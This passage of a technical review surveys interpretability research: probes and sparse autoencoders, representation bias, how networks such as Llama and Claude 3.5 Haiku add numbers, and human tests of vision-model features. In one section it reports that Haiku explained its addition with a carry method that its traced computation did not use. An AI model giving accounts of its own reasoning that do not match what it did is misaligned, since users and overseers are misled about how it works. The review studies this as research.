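A training procedure selected the latents in the first row to reproduce the probe's reading, without using the model's answers. Removing them still changed almost as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction, which changed 18.1 per cent. Unlike the selection in the third row, this procedure accounted for how active each latent was. A latent with an alignment of 4 and an activity of 0.1 contributes only 0.4 to the reading, while one with an alignment of 1 and an activity of 3 contributes 3.

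The probe had therefore found something the model used, though looking only at its weights was a poor way to locate it. The effect was also narrow. In one test of the shared latents, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and the model became slightly less accurate instead of more honest. The main results come from one layer of one model, with one autoencoder and one task.

### Why simple features dominate similarity scores

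Embedding-based measures have a related problem, because the features that vary most in a network's activations don't necessarily affect its answers most. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

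In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard feature about 5 per cent. Both features affected the outputs. Pushing the activations along the direction for either feature could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every input, without changing its answers about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller push than the easy one.

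A small example shows how this affects RSA. Suppose a network detects whether the objects in a picture are red and whether their number is odd. One hidden unit is 3 for red and −3 for any other colour, and another is 1 for odd and −1 for even. Each output depends only on the sign of one unit, so both can always be correct, but colour accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. The table gives the squared distance between the hidden activations for two pictures, in this network and in two others that each have only one of the units.

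| The two pictures differ in | Both features | Colour only | Odd or even only |
|---|---|---|---|
| odd or even | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| colour | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| both | 40 | 36 | 4 |

Four pictures, one for each combination, give two pairs of each kind. The distances in the first network correlate at 0.99 with those in the colour network and at −0.41 with those in the odd-or-even network. RSA would rate the first network and the colour network as nearly identical, although the colour network cannot distinguish odd from even.

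Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Networks that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly alike, and in some cases they looked more like networks that computed easy features than like one another.

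Training order explains part of the bias, since networks usually learn easy features first. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Hard features can also be computed in more ways. For example, "exactly one of A and B" could be computed from "A or B" and "not both", or from "A without B" or "B without A". These routes produce different similarity matrices. The differences arise in ordinary training, whereas Braun and colleagues' elephants came from deliberate changes to the weights.

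The bias is common but not universal. It appeared in transformers and in some image networks, where colour dominated shape. But in one experiment with ResNets, another kind of image network, shape dominated colour even though the networks learned colour first. Some combinations of training settings also slightly favoured hard features. The bias can also affect behaviour. New classifiers trained on a network's activations relied more on the easy feature when both features predicted the right label well.

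This weakens inferences from both low and high concept-alignment scores. A low score may mean only that a concept makes up a small part of a model's vectors, as could be the case for typicality in language models. A high score may come from a few simple properties that people and the model both represent strongly, even though they differ on all the subtler ones.

Other tools share the bias. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions in which a network's activations varied most, its accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. They expect sparse autoencoders to have the same weakness, because training rewards them most for reconstructing whatever varies most.

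### Evidence that a network uses a concept

Lampinen and colleagues' 2025 paper adopts a practical standard from philosophy and neuroscience. A pattern of activity represents something if researchers can reliably read that information from it, and if changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. For a human concept, a good case would combine these results:

- The model's answers follow the concept on new inputs, including ones where simpler cues disagree with it. A test of counting should include pictures in which two large objects cover more area than five small ones.
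- A probe can read the concept on new inputs, and does clearly better than it does on a suitable control task, on the raw input or on an untrained network. The last comparison matters because Lampinen and colleagues could read their easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy.
- Changing what the probe reads changes the answer to the one that the new value requires. Setting the count to 5 should produce "5", and not merely a different number.
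- Random changes of the same size have much less effect, and the model's answers about other properties stay the same.

Huang and Chang's network meets only part of this standard. It counts perfectly. The count can be read from the CLS token, and it influences the output through that token in the final layers. But replacing a whole token also replaces everything else in it, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the count. The pictures also contained only black squares and rectangles aligned with the network's patches, so they are a narrow test of whether it has anything like a person's concept of number.

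Failed tests are harder to interpret because a better probe may find information that a simpler one missed, and a network may contain a second copy of something that researchers have removed. Successful interventions also provide incomplete evidence. A strong intervention can overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the answer, and researchers can intervene only on features they have already found, often with tools that favour the strongest signals. Showing that a network uses a concept is therefore easier than showing that the concept accounts for its answers.

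## Addition: correct answers, stated methods and actual mechanisms

Researchers have a better chance of fully explaining how a network adds than how it counts objects in pictures. Addition is exactly defined, anyone can check an answer, and they have traced how several networks do it.

To work out 36 + 59, people learn at school to start with the ones. 6 + 9 is 15, so they write 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9, and the answer is 95. In general, if a and b are the two digits in a column and c is the carry coming into it,

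answer digit = (a + b + c) mod 10

carry out = 1 if a + b + c ≥ 10, otherwise 0

where "mod 10" means the remainder after dividing by 10. The method runs from right to left, but language models write numbers from left to right. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the leading 1 is there only because of a carry that starts in the ones column, and a model has to write it before any of the digits that follow.

### Small networks that compute carries

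Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) only on addition, subtraction or both. An earlier single-layer network had reached 99 per cent accuracy. It worked out each column's carry from that column's two digits alone, so it couldn't pass a carry through several columns. For 555 + 446 it gave 0901 instead of 1001. It correctly carried from the ones to the tens, but it carried nothing from the tens to the hundreds because 5 + 4 is only 9 without the incoming carry.

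The newer networks have two or three layers and sort the columns into three kinds:

- A column whose digits add up to 10 or more certainly produces a carry (1).
- A column whose digits add up to 8 or less certainly doesn't (0).
- A column whose digits add up to 9 is uncertain (U), because it produces a carry only if it receives one.

An uncertain column (U) takes its value from the next column to the right. In 555 + 446, the columns are U, U and 1, so both uncertain columns become 1 and the answer correctly starts with 1. This gives the same carries as the school method, but it suits a network that has to write the leftmost digit first.

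Quirke and colleagues trained 46 networks, with extra examples of long chains of carries because early versions had failed on them. Twenty-nine of the networks got fewer than ten questions in a million wrong. In all 27 accurate networks that could add, an automated search found parts that carried out every step, and disabling those parts had the expected effects. The steps were in different places in different networks.

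In one five-digit network, the researchers kept only the 48 components (out of 152) that the search had identified and replaced the rest with average values. The network kept 94 per cent of its accuracy, but it kept none when they chose the 48 components at random. With a harsher replacement method, it kept 62 per cent, so the map of the circuit may be incomplete. In four networks, the researchers also changed only the carry that decided a particular answer digit. That digit changed, and matched changes that they expected to have no effect had none.

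### Number dials in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 (August is the eighth month) to get 14, then converts 14 into February. Its vectors for the months form a circle, much as people picture the calendar, but it does not find the answer by moving six steps round that circle.

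The sum is spread over several circular codes. Each works like a dial with T positions, on which the number n puts the hand at an angle of 2πn/T. Feucht and colleagues found dials with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions. Turning a hand by 36 positions and then by 59 more gives the position for the sum:

| Positions on the dial | 36 | 59 | 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
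| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 20 | 16 | 19 | 15 |
| 50 | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

No dial needs a carry from another. The dial with 100 positions could represent the sum by itself, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. Dials with fewer positions place them further apart. On the two-position dial, for instance, 95 is directly opposite 94 and 96. When the researchers disabled the two neurons that handle odd and even sums, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. Kantamneni and Tegmark had already proposed a similar "Clock" method for three mid-sized language models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*.

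The best evidence comes from copying activations between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of Llama's activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February", the fourteenth month counting from January, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied from a month question into an addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or sometimes exactly 100 more, in over 60 per cent of cases. One month after August and thirteen months after August are both September, but copying from the first question gave 9 and copying from the second gave 21, so the copied activations contained the sum and not just the final month.

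They also found 28 neurons in one layer that performed most of this computation. Disabling them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Disabling all the other neurons of that kind in the layer cut it only to 86 per cent, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers.

The circle of months is therefore another structure that researchers can read from a network but that does not drive the computation in question. An embedding-based measure could correctly show that Llama arranges the months as people do, and still mislead anyone who assumed that Llama uses this arrangement to work out the answer. The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards, and it doesn't explain how the model converts 14 to February. The researchers had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal to steer the answers with the dials alone, so the dials may not be the whole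 mechanism.

### Haiku's two paths and its explanation

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 and found two main paths that run in parallel. One deals only with the last digits and works like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The other estimates the sum as roughly 92. Combining the two results gives 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

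The last-digit path is also active outside arithmetic problems. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in an academic citation where the model had to predict the year of a journal volume from the volume number, which ended in 6, and the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the feature influences the answer. Llama's dials also separate the last digit from the approximate size, but the two teams used different tools on different models, and the mechanisms may not be alike in other ways.

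When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones column to get 15 and carrying the 1. This method is correct, but the researchers found no such steps in the computation they traced. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that gave it no insight into its own method. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) notes that models' explanations are often plausible but may have no connection with the computation behind a decision, and tests whether training can make the explanations accurate.

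This differs from the failures in which a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it. Haiku's answer was correct, and the method it described was a valid way to do the addition.

Working that a model writes before its answer can affect that answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards, because the model can read the working while producing the rest. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested this in several versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model. In the final version, blocking the model's access to its own written statements about carries changed its later predictions more than blocking random passages did. Written carries can therefore be part of how a model adds, though not every written step necessarily describes what the model computes.

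### A carry that may have been the tens digit

If a network uses the school method, changing the carry inside it should change the answer in a predictable way. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts and computations inside language models, includes a test of this. Researchers use one of these methods to pick out activations that may represent the carry, then copy them from the model's run on one sum into its run on another.

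The result depends on which sums the researchers pair. In some pairs, the numbers being added have the same tens digits but only one sum has a carry, as in 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. Other pairs are random. The table shows the results expected if the copied part holds the carry, and those expected if it holds the tens digit of the answer.

| Original sum | Copied from | If it holds the carry | If it holds the tens digit |
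|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 75 = 92 | 11 + 71 = 82 | 82 | 82 |
| 17 + 25 = 42 | 30 + 47 = 77 | 32 | 72 |

In the first row, the two hypotheses predict the same answer. On pairs like this, the researchers seemed to find the carry in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They called the same approach "a total failure" on random pairs, and concluded that the apparent carry was probably the tens digit of the answer. An intervention can change the output exactly as predicted even when researchers have identified the wrong variable, if the right and wrong variables predict the same output in every test case.

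Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that their mostly linear methods can't isolate. The first explanation fits well with the dials that Feucht and colleagues later reported in the same model. Their comparison of 9 with 21 also shows how to avoid this kind of mistake, because it used questions in which the sum differs from the number of the final month.

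Dalton had a related problem with Olmo. Probes could read carries from its activations, but swapping the part that was supposed to hold the carry produced the complete predicted answer in only 8 of 64 test pairs, even in the final version. Copying whole activations, a simpler method, never produced it. Dalton cannot tell whether the model has no usable representation of the carry or the interventions missed it.

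### Sums that could tell the mechanisms apart

A network could get 95 by any of these methods, so a correct answer to 36 + 59 is almost no evidence of how it adds. Harder or more unusual questions can provide more evidence.

The single-layer network would appear to add almost perfectly if tested on random sums. Two random digits add up to 9 only one time in ten, so five particular columns all add up to 9 in about one sum in 100,000. Someone who knows about the problem can test for it directly with 55,555 + 44,446.

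On a behavioural test, Llama would appear to know the calendar fairly well. It correctly answered 82 per cent of the questions that involved adding up to 12 months. Most errors came from questions that run past the end of a cycle, such as two months after December. A network that moved round a circle should have no special trouble at December, while one that adds first has to turn 14 into 2. The errors are only a hint that Llama adds first, since questions that cross the new year may also be rarer in the training text.

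A tester who asked Haiku to show its working would wrongly conclude that it uses the school method. Its mistakes might be more informative. Someone who forgets the carry in 36 + 59 gets 85, and this error always makes the answer too low. A system that combines an estimate of the total with the correct last digit could get either 85 or 105 if its estimate was poor. It could also get 63 or 83 for 32 + 41, which has no carry to forget.

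In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) analysed addition mistakes on a large scale. They asked models from 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits each and give only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, though much less for a version of Gemini that could run code. Two kinds of error accounted for 63 per cent of GPT-5's mistakes, 88 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one, the model lined up the numbers wrongly, as if it had shifted one of them sideways. The other was a close carry error, in which the model carried from a column that added up to 9 or failed to carry from one that added up to 10.

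Error patterns can rule out some mechanisms, but quite different mechanisms may produce the same pattern. The close carry errors look more like the result of an approximate method than of forgotten carries, since a carry from 17 should be as easy to forget as one from 10. But the single-layer network's 0901 is also a close carry error, because the hundreds column should have come to 10, and that network applied an exact but incomplete rule rather than estimating.

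### What the circuit adds to correct answers

There are 10 billion possible addition questions with two five-digit numbers, counting numbers with leading zeros. Quirke and colleagues tested each network on a million questions, so they tested a five-digit network on one in 10,000 of those. We can be confident about its answers to the rest only if we have some reason to think those questions resemble the ones tested.

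Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, make this point with the example of a doctor who asks a model to diagnose an unusual case. The model's record on similar cases would help, but which cases are similar depends on the causes of the disease, which the doctor is still trying to find out. They argue that trust in a new case has to rest on something that stays the same across cases, which means the process inside the model.

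The small networks come closest to meeting this demand. The rule with three kinds of column gives the right carries for every possible sum, so a network that follows it should also get untested sums right. But the evidence that a network follows the rule comes from a limited number of interventions, and most of the detailed ones were on four networks. The evidence also doesn't cover numbers longer than those a network was trained on.

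There is less reason to expect Haiku to add other numbers correctly. Its last-digit table could be exact, but the combined method works only when its estimate is within 5 of the true sum, and the trace of 36 + 59 does not show how often the estimate is that close for other sums.

Queloz and Beckmann add that language models combine many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability, so a sound mechanism does not ensure correct answers unless the model uses it and it controls the output. For example, Llama often got questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. When Feucht and colleagues copied its activations from these failed questions into an addition problem, the model gave the correct sum (30 in this example) 63 per cent of the time. It had often added correctly and then failed to turn the sum into a month. Someone who knew only about the addition circuit would therefore have expected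 the right month, and the wrong answer alone might have suggested that the model could not add.

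## Whether human-aligned vision models have features people can understand

Unlike addition, the features that a vision model uses to recognise a turtle have no exact definition to check them against, so researchers have to test whether people can understand them. If models that agree with people also had features that people understand, researchers could measure one and infer the other.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested whether more human-aligned vision models have features that are easier to understand. Across six models, features were easier to understand in those whose broad groupings of objects matched people's. Matching people on fine visual detail, or relying on the same parts of a picture, made no clear difference. With so few models, the finding is promising but not yet established.

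### Matching units to a list of concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) described an early way to compare models that needed few human judgements. They scored single units of image networks against about 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, object parts and scenes. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent, then used the Jaccard index to compare those regions with the ones people had labelled with a concept. If a unit's regions cover 100 pixels, lamps cover 200 and the two overlap in 20, the score is 20/280, or 0.07. A unit counted as a detector for its best concept if it scored above 0.04, and a layer's interpretability was the number of different concepts its units detected.

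Bau and colleagues then rotated the activations of one layer at random, which reduced the number of concepts with a detector by 80 per cent. Such a rotation need not change a network's outputs or its similarity matrix, so two networks can get the same concept-alignment scores even if one has far more readable units.

The method can recognise only concepts on its list. Raters found 71 per cent of its labels descriptive for units in the last convolutional layer tested, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, where units respond to simple patterns that the list covers poorly, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concluded that interpretability is relevant to how useful a representation is for new tasks. Later tests with people did not find that more capable models have more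 understandable features.

### Choosing the picture that activates a unit

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the largest of these tests in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Online workers saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Random guessing would be correct half the time. The study collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units from nine models.

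Workers were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model when the example images were photographs, and no model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest. Models that were more accurate or made more human-like decisions did not score higher. There were reasons to expect newer models to do better, since larger models have more units and so should need less superposition, and models trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's. Scores fell sharply when the two new images differed less in how strongly they activated the unit.

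Colin and colleagues found that people can succeed at this test by elimination. If the images that activate a unit least all show corn, people can rule out a new picture of corn without knowing what activates the unit. To measure the effect, they replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about it. Workers were still right 60.0 per cent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

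In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's new baseline, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead by 27 points to 23. This reversal depends on how the scores are corrected. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline, and ViT-B/32 about 46. Both models gained about 57 per cent of the points available to them, so a fair reading is that the test could not distinguish them.

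### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that have no wrong option to rule out. They also used the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of single units, which often respond to several unrelated things.

Two of the six vision transformers, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets for general use. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone. All except ViT-S were of similar size, so ViT-B is the fair comparison for the foundation models. The autoencoders had 3,840 latents each for ViT-S and 7,680 for the other models.

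To test comparable features in every model, the researchers picked one image from each of 559 broad categories. They trained a simple classifier on each model's activations and took the three latents that contributed most to the classifier's decision about each image. This gave 1,677 trials per model, covering 545 to 1,305 different latents depending on the model.

Participants saw an artificial image made to activate the latent strongly, nine photographs that activated it, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it responded. They then did one of two tasks:

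- In the pointing task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the latent to respond.
- In the describing task, they wrote a short description of what the latent represents and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

The researchers scored each click against a heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and m the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

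0.5 · p/m if p < m, and otherwise 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m)

A click on a spot of average activation always scores 0.5, and a click on the strongest spot scores 1. Suppose a latent responds to a small area, so that 80 per cent of the pixels are below average (m = 0.8). A click on a spot with higher activation than 90 per cent of the pixels then scores 0.75. For a latent with a more even response (m = 0.5), a click at the same percentile scores 0.9.

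Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.5 for the even latent and only 0.35 for the concentrated one. This makes the test somewhat harsher on concentrated latents. A more serious problem is that someone with no idea what a latent means will probably click on the main object instead of clicking at random, and the latent may often respond there. The researchers do not report a control for this like the one they ran on the older test.

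The plausibility score measures how similar a description is to small crops of the nine photographs, taken around the spot where the latent responds most. A CLIP model computes this similarity, and mismatched descriptions and crops give a chance level of 0.19. The agreement score measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same latent are, using a language model that compares sentences.

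About 440 people took part. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed checks on attention, practice trials and time taken.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing (out of 100) | 80.3 | 86 | 71 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
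| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on pointing, plausibility and agreement. The differences in plausibility look small because the scale is short, but SigLIP's margin over chance (0.063) is about a quarter smaller than ViT-B's (0.083).

The gap persisted in several checks. Different vision-language models gave similar plausibility rankings. A second autoencoder, trained from a different random start, recovered between 50 and 84 per cent of the latents, depending on the model. Counting only those latents changed the pointing scores by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models stayed ahead. With heatmaps from another method, ViT-B still came first, but ViT-S fell below DINOv3 and CLIP. The supervised models may also have had an advantage because the test images and the classifier that chose the latents came from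 ImageNet, the usual training set for such models.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on pointing and agreement, and across the study confidence was only weakly related to plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). One likely reason is that people who see nine photographs with an obvious common subject tend to name that subject, whether or not the latent responds to it. In one example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" matched the whole photographs equally well, but the second description matched the crops better. A person who wrote "stingray" could be confident and still miss what the latent responds to. Some researchers treat DINOv2's features as a standard for interpretable representations, perhaps partly because people feel they understand them.

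### What went with understandable features

The researchers correlated the three interpretability scores with other properties of the six models. One was locality, the degree to which a latent responds to a small part of an image. They measured it with

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where x lists the n pixel values of a heatmap, ‖x‖₁ is their sum and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, a heatmap of (1, 0, 0, 0) has a locality of 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) has 0.59, and (1, 1, 1, 1) has 0.

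They also measured several kinds of agreement with people. Coarse similarity concerns broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, and fine similarity concerns differences within a category, such as between two butterflies. The coarse measures used the THINGS odd-one-out data and the Levels dataset.

| | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
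| Coarse similarity (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Coarse similarity (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine similarity (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Fine similarity (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Relying on the same image regions | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Labelling every pixel (segmentation) | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Telling objects apart (grouping) | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

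Only the results in the first two rows are statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that understandable features are associated with locality and coarse agreement, and that task performance is "largely orthogonal" to interpretability.

The second conclusion is too strong. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant, so 0.82 is significant and −0.77 is not, although they are about equally far from zero. The data do not show that models that segment better have less understandable features, but they cannot rule out a fairly strong trade-off. DINOv3 is a better reason to doubt a trade-off, because it is among the most capable of the six, its training explicitly encourages local features, and people pointed to its features almost nine points more accurately than to DINOv2's.

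The positive results also need caution. Including the appendices, the paper reports 33 correlations between interpretability and some other property of the models. Seven are significant at the usual level, where chance alone would produce one or two, but the paper doesn't mention correcting for the number of tests. The three interpretability scores are also strongly correlated with one another (0.80 to 0.84), so the seven results amount to about two findings that each appear several times. Under the strictest standard correction, only the correlation of 0.99 between locality and plausibility would remain significant.

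The paper labels these figures as Spearman correlations, which depend only on how the models rank. With six models and no ties, a Spearman correlation can be 0.83, 0.89 or 0.94, but nothing in between, so 0.84, 0.85 and 0.91 could be Spearman correlations only if some models tied. They look like ordinary (Pearson) correlations, which one or two extreme models can strongly affect.

Locality has a further weakness as a predictor, because the researchers calculated it from the same kind of heatmap that they used to score clicks and choose crops. Agreement between descriptions is the only score that does not depend on heatmaps in this way, and its correlation with locality is the lowest of the three. (Participants did see heatmaps before writing.)

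For coarse similarity, the result on the second dataset points in the same direction but is not significant. The two results could easily reflect the same underlying relationship, since six models are too few to distinguish 0.60 from 0.85. The larger problem is that nobody changed a model's agreement with people and then tested its features. The six models differ in training data, objective and much else. Training on category labels, for example, might produce both human-like groupings and nameable features without either causing the other. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that locality and coarse agreement may vary together across models. They suggest training models on odd-one-out judgements to make features more understandable, which would also properly test whether agreement is the cause.

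If the link is real, it holds for only one kind of agreement between models and people. Zimmermann and colleagues found no link when they looked at whether a model makes the same decisions as people, and several of Colin and colleagues' near-zero correlations concerned fine detail and image regions. Calling a model "human-aligned" without saying in what respect gives little idea of whether people will understand its features.

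### Matching latents to annotated concepts

Because tests with people are expensive, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues proposed a substitute in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026). Their method returns to Bau and colleagues' approach. It matches latents to concepts that people have already annotated, such as the bird attributes in CUB and the objects in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

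They treat a latent as either active or inactive for each photograph and score how well this predicts the concept using F1, which combines precision (the share of active cases that have the concept) and recall (the share of cases with the concept that are active):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

One concept may be split among several latents, so they also build small groups. Suppose photographs 1 to 4 show striped bellies. Latent A is active for 1 and 2, and latent B for 3, 4 and 5. Their F1 scores are 0.67 and 0.57, but the rule "A or B is active" scores 0.89. The program adds whichever latent best covers the cases still missing, and stops when the score no longer improves or the group reaches a maximum size, normally three. Groups consistently did better than single latents. (Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders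 with Curated Concepts*, match a language model's latents to THINGS concepts through machine-written explanations, so their matches depend on how good those explanations are.)

A latent can match a concept because the two tend to occur together. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one thing in a photograph, such as turning a bird's plain breast spotted or removing an umbrella from a street. After filtering out failed edits, they had 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes. They calculated

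score = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Here Δ_add is the average change in whether the added concept's latents are active, and Δ_rem is the same for the removed concept. Suppose that over 100 edits from plain to spotted, the "spotted" latents switch on in 40 and off in 5, while the "plain" latents switch off in 30 and on in 10. Then Δ_add is 0.35 and Δ_rem is −0.20, so the score is 0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55. Latents for attributes that an edit should not have affected changed in about 21 per cent of cases for birds and 12 per cent for scenes.

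These edits change the picture rather than directly changing the model's activations, so they test whether a latent responds to spots themselves or to something that usually appears with them. They don't test whether the model uses the latent.

The two scores sometimes diverged. For one common type of autoencoder trained on CLIP's activations for the bird photographs, matching improved as the number of latents grew to 2,048, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. More latents allow more accidental matches, and even untrained autoencoders matched more concepts as they grew, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained score. They recommend autoencoders of moderate size, although the decline in response to edits was much milder for DINOv2, and one type of autoencoder kept improving at larger sizes on some data. Their largest autoencoder had 4,096 latents, fewer than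 most in Colin and colleagues' study, but they trained on far fewer images, so the best size may not carry over.

Both new scores dropped clearly when untrained autoencoders replaced trained ones. Some existing measures of interpretability hardly changed, and one was higher for the untrained autoencoder. Any measure of interpretability should pass this check, though it is a minimal one.

Klotz and colleagues define interpretability as alignment with annotated concepts, so their method cannot test whether features that align with those concepts are easier for people to understand. Colin and colleagues make the same objection to Network Dissection. Examples from the Klotz study show how a feature can match a concept poorly and still be understandable. The latent that best matched "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. The latents for "orange upperparts"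 also responded to birds that were orange underneath. Both count as poor matches, yet anyone looking at the pictures could say "tennis" or "orange bird" and would probably predict correctly which other pictures the latents respond to.

### Reading a model through its confusions

People can also learn about a model's concepts without looking for features. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024) compare a model's uncertainty with a human-written hierarchy of concepts. They assume that a model confuses things it treats as similar, so a model with human-like categories should confuse an apple with other fruit more often than with a motorcycle.

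The method takes the probability a model gives to each possible answer and adds up the probabilities within each broader category. It then calculates how much of the model's uncertainty disappears at the broader level, measuring uncertainty by the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 per cent:

| The three answers | Entropy over answers | Entropy over categories |
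|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of tree | 1.37 | 0 |
| Shark (60%), whale, dolphin | 1.37 | 0.97 |
| Elephant, mushroom and something unrelated | 1.37 | 1.37 |

In the first case, the model confidently classifies the image as a tree and is uncertain only about the kind. In the last, the human categories explain none of the model's confusion. The middle case results partly from the hierarchy, which puts sharks with fish and whales with mammals, although sharks and whales look alike in a small picture.

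Boggust and colleagues applied this method to an image classifier that was right 67.7 per cent of the time on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. The model settled on one class or one broader category in nearly half of its decisions, but those decisions accounted for only 18 per cent of its mistakes. In half of its mistakes, it spread its probability over at least four unrelated concepts. The category *people* accounted for 74 per cent of its uncertainty about pictures of men, women, boys, girls and babies, while one of the two vehicle categories accounted for little of its uncertainty about pictures of the vehicles in it. That vehicle category is arbitrary, because the dataset's designers put exactly five classes in every category.

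The method explains a model by describing its behaviour, using only words that people already know. Three language-model researchers used it on older models such as BERT. For a composer called Push Button, one model's top answer was wrong, but it had assigned all its probability to kinds of artist. One of the researchers suggested that the model could answer "artist" in such cases. They also found that the model often confused lawyers with painters, and suspected that the training data was the cause. Four medical coding experts used the method to examine the labels in a hospital dataset and found that coders had often used vague "unspecified" codes. The method can therefore find problems in data before anyone trains a model.

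The method assumes that a model confuses two categories because it treats them as similar, which is a weaker assumption than the results suggest. A model may also confuse a shark with a whale because the picture is too blurred to show the difference. When a model is confidently right, there is no confusion to analyse. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe the outputs as a proxy for internal representations. The results therefore show which categories a model's answers are consistent with, not how the model represents them.

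It is also unclear how much the method improves people's understanding. The seven experts explored the tool in interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, and the study did not compare it with any other method. They found the results informative, but so did the participants who were confident about DINOv2. A better test would show people a model's past confusions, ask them to predict its next mistakes, and compare their predictions with those of people who had seen only the model's accuracy.

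## Training and steering models toward human concepts

When a model's concepts differ from people's, researchers can try to change them by training the model further, or steer the model while it runs. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues retrained several vision models to judge similarity more like people do. The retrained models agreed better with people and did better on most of the ordinary vision tasks tested. Nobody seems to have tested whether their features became easier to understand.

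### From human choices to retrained models

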